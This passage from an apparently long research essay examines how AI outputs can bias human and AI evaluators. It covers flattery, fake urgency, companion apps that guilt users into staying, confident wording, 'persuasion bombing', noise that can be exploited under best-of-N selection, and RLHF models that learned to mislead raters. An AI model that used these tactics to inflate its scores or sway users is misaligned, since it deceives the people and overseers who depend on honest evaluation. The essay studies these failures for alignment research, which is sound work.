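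Most of the experimental evidence comes from studies of shopping. In a master's thesis, *The time is ticking*, Tiemessen compared 245 online participants who saw no special offer, a discount, or a discount with a fake countdown timer. The timer could affect which product people chose, but it made some people sceptical and seemed to weaken the appeal of the discount. Raters of AI answers may respond differently, since they seldom lose anything by waiting.

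AI systems also seem to use urgency rarely. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports an experiment with 233 people in which urgency made up 3.0% of the tactics that AI agents used in conversations about financial decisions and 0.3% in conversations about emotional ones. Attempts to make the person feel good made up 29.8% and 45.8%, respectively.

### Flattery

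A flattered evaluator may treat their good mood as a sign that the answer is good. Schwarz and Clore's work suggests that people are less likely to discount a good mood than a bad one.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed recent evidence in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Even when readers of a Reddit forum had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the poster's conduct in 51% of cases.

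In one experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with an AI model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, those who got endorsement rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the model's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. A developer who trained on those quality ratings would therefore reward endorsement.

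It is less clear that feeling flattered caused these effects. Cheng and colleagues varied whether the reply endorsed the user, not how pleased the user felt, and endorsement from an apparently impartial adviser is some evidence that the user behaved well. In another experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute. Endorsement made them feel about two points more in the right, twice the effect in the live conversations, although the praise was for conduct that wasn't theirs. The reply's tone, warm or machine-like, had no significant effect on how right they felt. Endorsing replies were also compared with disapproving ones, so some of the gap in rated quality may reflect annoyance at criticism rather than pleasure at praise.

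*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that flattery was the strategy most associated with successful persuasion. The link may not be causal, since persuaders may flatter people who already seem friendly. Liking an adviser also doesn't always change people's decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), 572 participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. They preferred the AI's advice to a person's, but neither changed how much they decided to give.

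### Emotional appeals

According to *Persuasion Index* (2026), fear leads people to seek protection, while anger leads them to judge by rules of thumb. *From Emotion to Expression* (2026) explains that a frightening message tends to work when it offers something feasible to do, but that people who feel threatened and helpless may deny or avoid it.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied apps that offer friendship or romance with a chatbot. In 200 conversations with each of six apps, GPT-4o played the user, chatted briefly and then said goodbye. Five of the apps responded with emotional manipulation in 37.4% of cases, for example by saying the user was leaving too soon. The sixth, a wellness app, never did.

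They then tested such replies on 1,161 people. Each participant chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, chose a farewell message and received one of six fixed replies. Participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| A hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
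| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| A demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| A plea that the chatbot needs the user | 42 | 0.9 |

Participants' ratings of their own feelings suggested that curiosity explained much of the response to the hint. Anger helped explain the extra messages after all five manipulative replies, but not the extra time. Guilt and enjoyment explained neither. De Freitas and colleagues collected these ratings after the conversation ended, so someone who had sent several irritated messages might have remembered more anger than they felt at first. Politeness may matter as much as emotion. In 250 conversations where people replied, 43% of the replies were polite and 75% repeated that the person was leaving.

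People can stay in a conversation without thinking it is good. In a later experiment in the series, the same tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app. A system trained to maximise time spent would learn to use these tactics, while one trained on users' ratings might learn to avoid them.

*Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) comes closer to a rater's task. It varied the emotional intensity of arguments while trying to keep their meaning the same. In more than half of the cases, this did not change how convincing people found the argument. When it did, emotion strengthened the argument more often than it weakened it.

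A deceptive system may persuade people better by distorting information or exploiting uncertainty than by manipulating their emotions. Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, showed 602 people AI-written arguments that used different deceptive strategies, and participants were most vulnerable to those two. When an argument opposed people's existing view, emotional manipulation worked better on those who cared little about the topic. In a smaller study where people thought aloud, some distrusted particular details but accepted the overall story.

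### Displayed confidence

People often take confidence as a sign of knowledge. This is reasonable when speakers are more confident in their correct claims than in their wrong ones. If a system sounds certain about everything, its confidence doesn't help listeners tell which of its claims are correct.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 888 people take a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each. Some worked alone, and others chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the correct or wrong answer to each question. Quiz takers could earn money for correct answers, and human persuaders could earn money for getting quiz takers to choose the assigned answer.

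| Persuader | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the truth | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who worked alone got 70.2% right. Claude therefore helped more than the paid humans when it argued for the truth and did more harm when it argued for something false.

The researchers suspected that expressed conviction was part of the reason. Claude used more "maximizers", words such as "completely" and "totally", and quiz takers complied more with persuaders who used them often. In a model that also included message length and three other features of the text, maximizers accounted for about 1.4 points of an eight-point advantage in compliance. But the study did not randomly assign these words, and Liu and colleagues warn that they may reflect some other feature of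 Claude's writing. DeepSeek v3 used maximizers even more often but was not significantly more persuasive than the humans overall. An experiment that added or removed these words without changing the argument would be a better test.

An AI system's confidence can also affect how sure people are of their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' confidence was about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale when the system showed high rather than low certainty.

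Claude's advantage over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly one point per question, mainly because people became harder to mislead. After people had stayed at least 80% confident in a correct answer that Claude argued against, their compliance fell from 73% to 61%. To build this resistance, people have to notice some of the errors. Jones and colleagues used questions that people found hard, and told only some participants whether their final answers were correct. With this feedback, people followed a consistently accurate model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without it, they followed the accurate model 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time. Raters of fuzzy tasks seldom learn the right answer, so they are more like the participants who got no feedback.

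### Persuasion bombing

An AI system can respond to questions about its answer by trying harder to persuade the user. In *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, Walsh describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 at first gave more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept its conclusion. When they challenged it further, it used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. The researchers call this persuasion bombing.

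The study is stronger evidence about what GPT-4 wrote than about its effect on the consultants. Stackpole (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* that the study included 244 consultants, so the 72 may have been those who chose to check the answer. They may have differed from the other consultants or received weaker recommendations. Another critic, Downes, points out that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. A business student might also defend an analysis that a professor challenged, and a sceptic is sometimes right to ask for more statistics.

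Other models often have the opposite fault. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models abandoned their answers in 56% of cases after a fully argued rebuttal and in 84.5% after one type of casual objection. Asking such a model whether it is sure is a poor check too, because its agreement is weak evidence of who was right.

In either case, a second verdict from the same conversation is not an independent repetition of the first, because the evaluator has since read new material that may have alarmed, reassured or flattered them. Walsh recommends checking facts outside the chat and having a separate AI system criticise the answer.

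### When the emotion is fitting

Emotional arousal alone is not evidence of exploitation, because the emotion may fit the facts. If a building is on fire, someone who reads the warning without alarm has probably not understood it. A student who has written an excellent proof should be pleased to hear so.

One reply is that an emotion is fitting only if it tracks facts the evaluator could state calmly. Suppose an AI assistant tells a researcher that a grant competition closes at midnight and recommends submitting the current draft. The researcher's alarm passes this test because they can explain that the funder rejects late applications and that its website gives tonight as the deadline.

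*Fake urgency*, an entry in an online catalogue of deceptive designs, describes a countdown timer for shops called Hurrify. The timer appeared to count down to the end of a sale, but by default it restarted when it reached zero. A shopper could calmly say that the sale ends in ten minutes, so this invented deadline also passes the test. The test should therefore also require that the facts are true and that the evaluator can check them without relying on the output. The researcher can look at the funder's website, and the shopper can come back when the timer has run out. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, in *Urgency and price reduction claims* (2023), draws a similar line between sales tactics that alert people to genuine offers and those that mislead or pressure them unfairly.

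Even if the midnight deadline is real, it gives the researcher a reason to decide by then but no evidence that the draft is good. If the competition closed next week, the researcher might sensibly spend the time rewriting, but their score for the draft's current quality should be the same. A higher score tonight would suggest that urgency had affected their judgment of quality.

Flattery is harder to catch this way. Cheng and colleagues found that replies that endorsed the user were less likely to consider the other person in a conflict, yet participants often described the models that gave them as "objective" or "fair". A user could calmly repeat true reasons from such a reply without noticing that they all favoured one side.

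### Judging again after a delay

Waiting gives an induced state time to fade. If an evaluator scores the hospital report 80 right after reading it and 57 the next day, the alarm it caused probably raised the first score.

But the score may also fall because the evaluator has forgotten a good argument. Rereading the report would remind them of the argument but might also alarm them again. It would be better for evaluators to list the report's reasons when they first read it and rescore it the next day using only that list, though an alarmed evaluator may write a biased list.

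A score that stays the same after a delay may still have been caused by the alarm. People remember their first verdict and may want to be consistent, or they may form a belief while frightened and keep it after they calm down. Someone who has refused to apologise on a chatbot's advice has a further reason to keep thinking they were right. Liu and colleagues did not measure how long their persuaders' effects lasted, so their results can't show whether a delay would have exposed the wrong answers. A delay also doesn't help the researcher with the midnight deadline, who can't wait until tomorrow to decide.

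### Removing praise and urgency

In another test, a writer removes the compliments, countdowns and emotional language from an output. One set of evaluators then scores the original, and another scores the stripped version. If the original scores higher, something in the removed material raised its score.

The stripped version, like any paraphrase, may lose a reason. If it omits the midnight deadline in the assistant's message, the researcher loses a fact they need.

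The opposite failure is to leave the main influence in place. Cheng and colleagues found that endorsement affected people's sense of being right as much in a machine-like tone as in a warm one, so removing the warmth would have changed little. They also tried neutral replies, but people often read these as approval.

An AI output can affect an evaluator through the reasons it selects, even without any praise. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), about 64% of the considerations an ordinary chatbot raised were supporting ones, and participants moved towards the considerations it brought up. Correcting this imbalance would mean adding the missing reasons on the other side, so the result would no longer be a neutral rephrasing.

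### Measuring the state

Researchers can also use mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect passes through the evaluator's state. They measure the state, then estimate how much the output changes it and how much the verdict changes with it among people who read the same output. Multiplying the two estimates gives the indirect effect. If praise raises goodwill by 2 points, and each point of goodwill adds 3 points to the score, the indirect effect is 6 points. Under strong assumptions, this product estimates the first bracket in the equation above.

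The second step is the weak point because an experimenter can randomly assign the praise but not how each person feels about it. If generous people both feel warmer and give higher scores, the analysis will exaggerate the effect of warmth. Asking about a feeling before the verdict may draw attention to it and change its influence, while asking afterwards relies on memory, as in the study of companion apps. Some people may not notice that they feel flattered.

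*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) avoids relying on people's memories by using an AI judge to look for cues in conversations, such as false urgency and appeals to guilt. It separately measures whether people changed their beliefs or agreed to act. But finding a cue doesn't show that the reader felt pressured or guilty, since many readers may ignore it.

An AI output can also affect the evaluator's state without raising the output's total score, because an opposing effect can offset the influence. In the mediation analysis by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek's overall advantage over human persuaders was close to zero. Its language appeared to raise compliance by about 3 points, while something the researchers had not measured lowered it by nearly 5.

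A large indirect effect doesn't prove exploitation, because a justified warning may persuade people mainly by alarming them. Suppose an auditor could establish that alarm accounted for 24 of the 25 points that the capital letters added to the hospital report's score. The capitals exploited the readers if the threat was minor, but may have corrected a mistake if it was serious and the readers had skimmed past the first warning. The auditor has to find out how likely an attack was to distinguish these cases.

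## Occasion noise and exploitable bias

An evaluator can give the same output different verdicts with no identifiable change in the evaluator's state. This random variation, called occasion noise, complicates every invariance check, because a verdict that changes after a rewording might have changed anyway. A consistent bias is usually more dangerous than noise, because a system that learns from verdicts can only learn to exploit errors that follow a pattern.

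### The parts of an error

In their book *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Sunstein separate a group's average error, which is its bias, from the scatter around that average, which is noise. If an error is the verdict minus the true value, the average of the squared errors is

mean squared error = bias² + noise².

Noise has three parts of its own:

noise² = level² + stable pattern² + occasion².

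Suppose the bias is 3 points, the level and pattern noise are 2 points each, and the occasion noise is 1 point.

| Part | Example | Size | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Raters as a group score answers too high | 3 | 9 |
| Level noise | One rater is more generous than the others | 2 | 4 |
| Stable pattern noise | One rater likes bullet points more than the others do | 2 | 4 |
| Occasion noise | A rater scores the same answer differently on another day | 1 | 1 |

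The total is 18. Averaging many verdicts from one rater removes only the occasion noise, which leaves 17. Averaging one verdict each from many independent raters removes all three kinds of noise and leaves 9, the square of the bias. A second verdict from the same rater lowers the total by 0.5, while one from a different rater lowers it by 4.5. This ratio is close to an estimate by the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler, quoted by Hai-Jew (2023) in *Book review*, that asking yourself a question twice gains about a tenth as much as asking someone else.

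Raters who share their training also share errors, so adding more of them may not help. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for this. If individual biases have variance σ² and any two panel members' biases have correlation ρ, the average of k members has variance

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

For a panel of 12 members whose biases have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the average bias is 0.91σ², hardly less than the σ² for one person. Averaging reduces the standard deviation of occasion noise to 29% of one member's, so the panel's verdicts become much steadier but remain almost as biased.

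An organisation can measure noise without knowing the right answer. In a noise audit, it gives the same case to several people who do the same job and compares their answers. Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* describes an audit at an insurance company, where executives expected about 10% variability among underwriters and the audit found about 55%. Occasion noise is harder to measure, because people who recognise a case tend to repeat their earlier answer.

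Bias is an average distance from the truth, so an audit of this kind cannot reveal it. Kahneman and his co-authors also say that the error equation does not apply to evaluative judgments, where the true value is hard to determine. An invariance check can still expose part of a bias. If an experimenter adds flattery to randomly chosen answers and their average score rises by 4 points, flattery has biased the raters by 4 points, whatever scores the answers deserved.

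### How selection turns luck into merit

Suppose a model writes 16 answers that all deserve a score of 60, and a rater scores each one with occasion noise that has a standard deviation of 10 points. The developer keeps the answer with the highest score. That score will average about 77.7, although the answer is no better than the other 15.

The excess is σm_N, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and m_N is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For 16 draws, m_N is about 1.77. If σ is 10 points, the excess would be 5.6 points with two answers and 25 with a hundred. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

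Choosing the lucky answer does no harm here, since all 16 are equally good. *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains that in experiments, regret depends on which option someone picks, not on the estimate of its value. The harm comes from believing the score, for example when someone reports that the model writes answers worth 78 or releases an answer because its score passed a safety threshold.

If the answers differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose their true quality also has a standard deviation of 10 points. The winner then scores about 25 points above the average, and half of that lead is due to luck. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) shows that differences in quality can only reduce the part due to luck.

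Selection can also hide harm when there is only one candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes a system worse by one standard deviation of the measurement noise. About 16% of tests will wrongly show an improvement. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a developer who keeps the change only after such a test will see an average measured gain of about 5 points, although the change lowers the true score by 10 points.

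A second rater who scores the winner without seeing the first score will give it 60 on average, which removes the excess due to luck. But suppose one of the 16 answers contains flattery that adds 15 points for every rater. That answer will win about 42% of the time, compared with 6% for an answer with no advantage, and the second rater will still score it 75 on average because both raters share the bias.

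Over thousands of prompts, the model learns to flatter because evaluators repeatedly prefer flattering answers. Random variation in their judgments favours a different kind of answer each time, so the model learns nothing consistent from it.

### When noise becomes exploitable

In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein compare a biased team to people in a shooting arcade whose shots all land in the same wrong place. An onlooker could predict where the next shot would land, but not if the shots were scattered at random. Training relies on similar consistency when it reinforces whatever earned high scores before.

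Whether an error is random depends on the information available to predict it. Suppose a rater's scores have occasion noise with a standard deviation of 10 points, and part of that noise is a time-of-day effect that adds 6 points in the morning and subtracts 6 in the afternoon. Time of day then accounts for 36 of the total variance of 100. A system that can choose to submit its answers only in the morning gains an average of 6 points on each, while a system with no information about the time gains nothing on average. If z is all the information a system has before it acts, the exploitable part of the noise is the average noise given z. Any regular effect of mood, tiredness or hurry could be exploited in the same way if the system can detect it.

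Kahneman and his co-authors count a rater's lasting peculiarities as noise because they vary across the group, while Arbuzov counts everything that stays with a rater as bias. If a chatbot talks to one person for months, that person's fondness for bullet points is as predictable to it as a bias the whole population shares, which is a reason to use Arbuzov's grouping when the concern is exploitation.

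A system can also benefit from noise it cannot predict if it chooses when to stop resubmitting an answer. If it could submit one answer 16 times and keep the highest score, it would gain 17.7 points, the same as from picking the highest-scoring of 16 equally good answers. Limiting resubmissions or averaging all the scores would prevent this.

Another way to benefit from noise is to produce answers that raters score erratically. Suppose the scores of 15 answers each have noise of 10 points, and the score of a 16th, ambiguous answer of the same average quality has noise of 20. The ambiguous answer will come top about 20% of the time, more than three times as often as if all the answers were equally noisy. It will come last just as often, but this doesn't matter to a developer who keeps only the top answer. The ambiguous answer would have no advantage in a single pairwise comparison.

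### Raters who have no settled preference

Occasion noise seems to depend on the task. In the three-day retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had called an answer "much better" favoured it again in 34 of 46 cases, compared with 17 of 29 for "slightly better". With so few cases, that gap could be chance, but the researchers tested their reward model only on the stronger preferences. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators were highly consistent when they saw pairs of responses again after a long delay and in reverse order. They were judging how similar the responses were, which may be easier than choosing between them.

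Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences, because raters sometimes have none to report. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question months apart. An answer from someone who has no opinion is called a non-attitude. A constructed preference, which the rater forms while judging, is easier to exploit because the writer of the response being rated largely controls which considerations come to mind.

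Some data with this kind of variation is still useful. A rater who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry formula can represent as a gap of 1.1 between their scores. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a preference can be reasonable, but they object to treating it the same way as a random answer or one that depends on wording or order.

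The researchers looked for inconsistency in two datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains 100 people's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful various prompts are. The researchers used a program that represents the meaning of sentences as numbers to find pairs of similar items rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, 35.7% of 673 pairs were inconsistent. For PRISM, the main text gives 19.9% of 683 pairs, while an appendix gives 54.9% of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold.

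Some PRISM raters scored the same response more than once. One person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and gave it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 such inconsistencies by hand. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 to be constructed preferences, and four to be measurement errors, such as a score of 47 for a response that only repeated the prompt. They thought the remaining case reflected a real but unsettled opinion.

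The greeting is good evidence of instability but weaker evidence about its cause. If the rater saw the greeting beside different alternatives each time, scale context could explain part of the difference between its scores. The researchers selected the 44 cases because the scores disagreed, so the counts do not measure how common non-attitudes are.

PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so the researchers used prompts they considered equivalent in meaning. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power while suppressing automatic shutdown. Averaging across raters helps separate individual noise from an effect of wording.

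| Subject of the two prompts | Share of raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points | Average harm scores |
|---|---|---|
| Education of a bank's executives | 5.0% | 6.2 and 6.2 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 and 64.7 |

Individual raters' scores were about equally unstable for the app and the reactor. For the app, the changes nearly cancelled out, so someone who chose the wording would gain almost nothing on average. For the reactor, the second wording lowered the average harm score by 15 points, a pattern that a system could learn.

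The reactor prompts may not be equivalent. Raising power output sounds more like a legitimate aim than rapidly increasing reactivity, so raters may have inferred different intentions. Similarly, only one of the app prompts rules out exploiting the weaknesses. There were only seven pairs, three of them supposedly equivalent, and a single researcher decided how raters should respond to each.

### Inconsistency and lenient harm ratings

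Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent raters were more lenient. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected in a random set of that person's scores to get an inconsistency ratio. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Across raters, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

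If verdicts become more lenient as they become less consistent, averaging more of them will not remove the bias. Random error can produce this bias because the scale has limits. Suppose a rater would score each of a set of harmful prompts 85 on a 0–100 scale, but answers at random a fifth of the time. Random answers average 50, so the overall average falls to 78. A system optimizing for low harm scores could therefore benefit from making dangerous text tedious or confusing to read, if that made raters answer at random more often.

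But the inconsistency ratio does not measure whether people repeat their verdicts. Prompts within one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater who separates a question about drug safety from a request to make drugs will have varied scores within that theme. A rater who gives every prompt about drugs a 90 will look consistent and severe. This difference could produce some of the correlation even if everyone's verdicts were perfectly stable.

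The paper reports that filtering out the less consistent raters flips the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters flipped 17 prompts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The paper does not explain how these counts give 18.6%. A fairer comparison would use random halves of the raters, since close classifications would sometimes flip with random halves too.

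Even a real difference between the groups would not show which group was right. Filtering might remove either careless raters or those who draw finer distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues say that whether filtering improves reward models remains an open question. They also point out that consistency checks miss a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something broader.

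### Choice blindness

People may not notice when someone misreports their verdict to them. In choice-blindness experiments, a researcher secretly replaces the option a participant chose with one they rejected, then asks them to explain the choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried this with 50 people who each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After four of the choices, the next page labeled the rejected answer as the participant's selection.

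Participants explicitly noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 people noticed none of their four swaps. One participant had chosen an answer linking Lucifer to the planet Venus as the morning star. The swapped answer said that Lucifer was itself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The 91% figure overstates how often people adopted the new choice. In 34.5% of trials, their explanation matched the answer they had originally picked, which suggests they remembered something about that answer. It matched the swapped answer in 21% of trials and was too vague to match either in 35.5%. The page showed only one answer, which made the swap harder to spot than it would be on a platform that shows both.

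A rater who misses a swap may still have chosen carefully, since someone can compare two answers well and forget a minute later which was which. The finding is a stronger warning against using raters' written reasons to check their choices, because people can give sensible-sounding reasons for choices they never made. In earlier experiments with faces, such swaps also influenced later choices. A chatbot that misreported a user's preference might therefore change that preference.

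AI judges failed in a different way, yielding more often to open urging than to false claims about what they had chosen. Wu told 15 models, without any pressure, that they had chosen the other answer. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases. Some models seem to have spotted the false claim by relying on the reasoning they had written earlier in the conversation. When the first reply contained only the choice, acceptance rose significantly in four models, and DeepSeek-R1's rate went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still rejected nearly every false claim. Openly urging the models to reconsider had a median success rate of 91.4% across the 13 models that Wu tested properly.

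### Why errors in close calls do more damage

Wu also reversed some of the recorded choices in a public set of 160,800 comparisons and trained reward models on the altered data. The table shows how often a small reward model trained this way preferred a different answer than a model trained on the original data did.

| Choices reversed | Share of preferences that changed |
|---|---|
| 30% at random | 20% |
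| The clearest 30% | 23% |
| The closest 30% | 40% |

Reversing some choices at random weakens the majority preference but usually doesn't change its direction. Suppose 60% of raters would choose A over B in one kind of close pair. If 30% of the recorded choices are reversed at random, A still wins 54% of the time, because 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, and the reward model learns a weaker preference for A. If every choice in pairs of this kind is reversed, A wins only 40% of the time, and the model learns to prefer B.

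By the same reasoning, reversing the clearest choices should do serious damage, but it did little more harm than random reversals. Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns disproportionately from close calls. During training, the model adjusts its scores in proportion to one minus the probability it gives to the recorded choice. A correctly labelled pair it already predicts with 95% confidence therefore has a tenth of the influence of an evenly balanced pair. But if the label on that clear pair were reversed, it would have more influence than the balanced pair, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps the remaining data can correct errors about obvious differences more easily than errors about subtle ones.

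Wu reversed all the choices among the closest pairs, which is worse than ordinary occasion noise. A rater who guesses on close calls will be right about half the time, which weakens the signal from those choices but doesn't reverse it. The experiment better models a bias that consistently tips close calls the wrong way, as flattery or a favoured position on the screen might.

Developers could easily miss the damage. Reversing 10% of choices at random lowered the reward model's accuracy on test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. When Wu reversed half of the choices, the data no longer contained any information about which answer people preferred. Using the resulting reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers was no better than picking at random, as judged by a model trained on the original data. Yet the corrupted model's own score for the winner kept rising as it had more answers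 to choose from, as the winner's curse predicts.

Random errors also made the reward model more dependent on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original data to 0.29 when Wu reversed 30% of the choices. With half of them reversed, the model's ranking of answers still correlated with their length at 0.39. The errors had no pattern for a language model to exploit, but the reward model trained on them predictably favored longer answers, which a language model can easily write.

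## Exploits that survive rephrasing, and sound arguments that do not

The invariance check can make two kinds of error. It can miss exploits that still work after neutral rephrasing, reordering and a change of evaluator state, and it can wrongly flag sound arguments that lose force under the same changes. The first error is especially dangerous in training, because training reinforces the exploits the check misses.

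### Content that misleads in any wording

A neutral rephrasing keeps false reasons as well as true ones. Suppose an AI report recommends a drug by citing a trial of 4,000 patients in which it halved the risk of stroke, but the trial never took place. Every faithful paraphrase will repeat this false claim, and the claim will persuade a rested evaluator as well as a tired one. The report exploits the evaluator's willingness to accept claims without checking them, and rewording doesn't change that willingness.

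If the trial did take place but two larger ones found no benefit, the report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. A neutral rephrasing isn't allowed to add reasons, so it also omits the other trials. Misleading people with selected truths is called paltering. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%, but also made paltering and unverified claims more common in a marketplace test.

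Errors of reasoning can be just as persistent. Someone might argue that a supplement lengthens life because people who take it live longer. But those people may also smoke less, which could explain the difference, and rephrasing the argument does not rule this out.

Raters may also share a moral blind spot. If none of them gives any weight to the suffering of farmed fish, every rater will approve a plan that saves money by increasing that suffering, however the plan is worded and whatever the time of day. Shared errors can last a long time even among experts. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that 19th-century physicists widely accepted without supporting evidence. Physicists changed their minds only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905, and moral questions have no comparable experiment.

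### Models that became better at convincing people

The best-known evidence that training can produce such exploits comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long texts and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Thirty-five freelancers then judged whether the answers were correct, with three minutes for each and access to the text. Ten students did the same for the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to run tests.

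| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model made for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model of general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs hardly changed. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they had not become lazier.

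Many of the new errors seem likely to survive rephrasing. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, it argued consistently for the wrong answer, invented more convincing statistics and quoted the text selectively. A paraphrase would preserve all of these features. However, training also made the wrong programs more tangled, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own, which the programs often passed. Rewriting such a program more cleanly might expose the error, so an invariance check could have caught some of these programs.

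Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems with the training. The software had cut the texts so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward models saw no text at all. This left the model little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full texts and used a newer model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the reward hacking disappeared. Cutting the texts again kept the newer model's accuracy close to chance but did not bring the reward hacking back, so the missing text may not be the whole explanation.

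In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues replied that cutting texts is common practice, and that withholding them from the reward model imitates people who have no time to read long sources. The critics re-examined only one of the three settings experimentally and did not repeat the human study. The acceptance rates in the table are therefore still good evidence that people can fall for such outputs, but much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces them.

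### Arguments too long to check

A long argument can also hide its error. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions before human judges. They found the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the opponent knew was there but could not locate.

To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that has about an even chance of being true, then asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second is false because F is false, and if A is false, only the first is false. The debater can split each assertion into two in a similar way without adding another error. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 assertions, one of them false, and a judge who checks 50 at random has about a 5% chance of finding it.

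The same thing can happen with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test proves that the number has factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater can still claim that the number has no factors below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but finding out which would take an enormous amount of computation.

Rephrasing or reordering the steps does not help the judge find the false one. Extra time helps little if even an expert could not find it. Honest arguments can also be long. In the physics debates, one honest argument had about 30 steps with less than half of it written out. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 30 independent steps should be only 74% sure that all of them hold. At 96% per step, the figure is 29%. The judge therefore has good reason to doubt both the honest and the dishonest argument, and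 both pass the invariance check.

### When more research increases confidence in errors

The check relies partly on giving an evaluator more time, but *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) shows that more time can strengthen a mistaken verdict. In its main experiment, 106 people answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave an initial probability, read an answer from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew that most, but not all, of the answers were right. Half of the participants also received research suggestions written by GPT-4.

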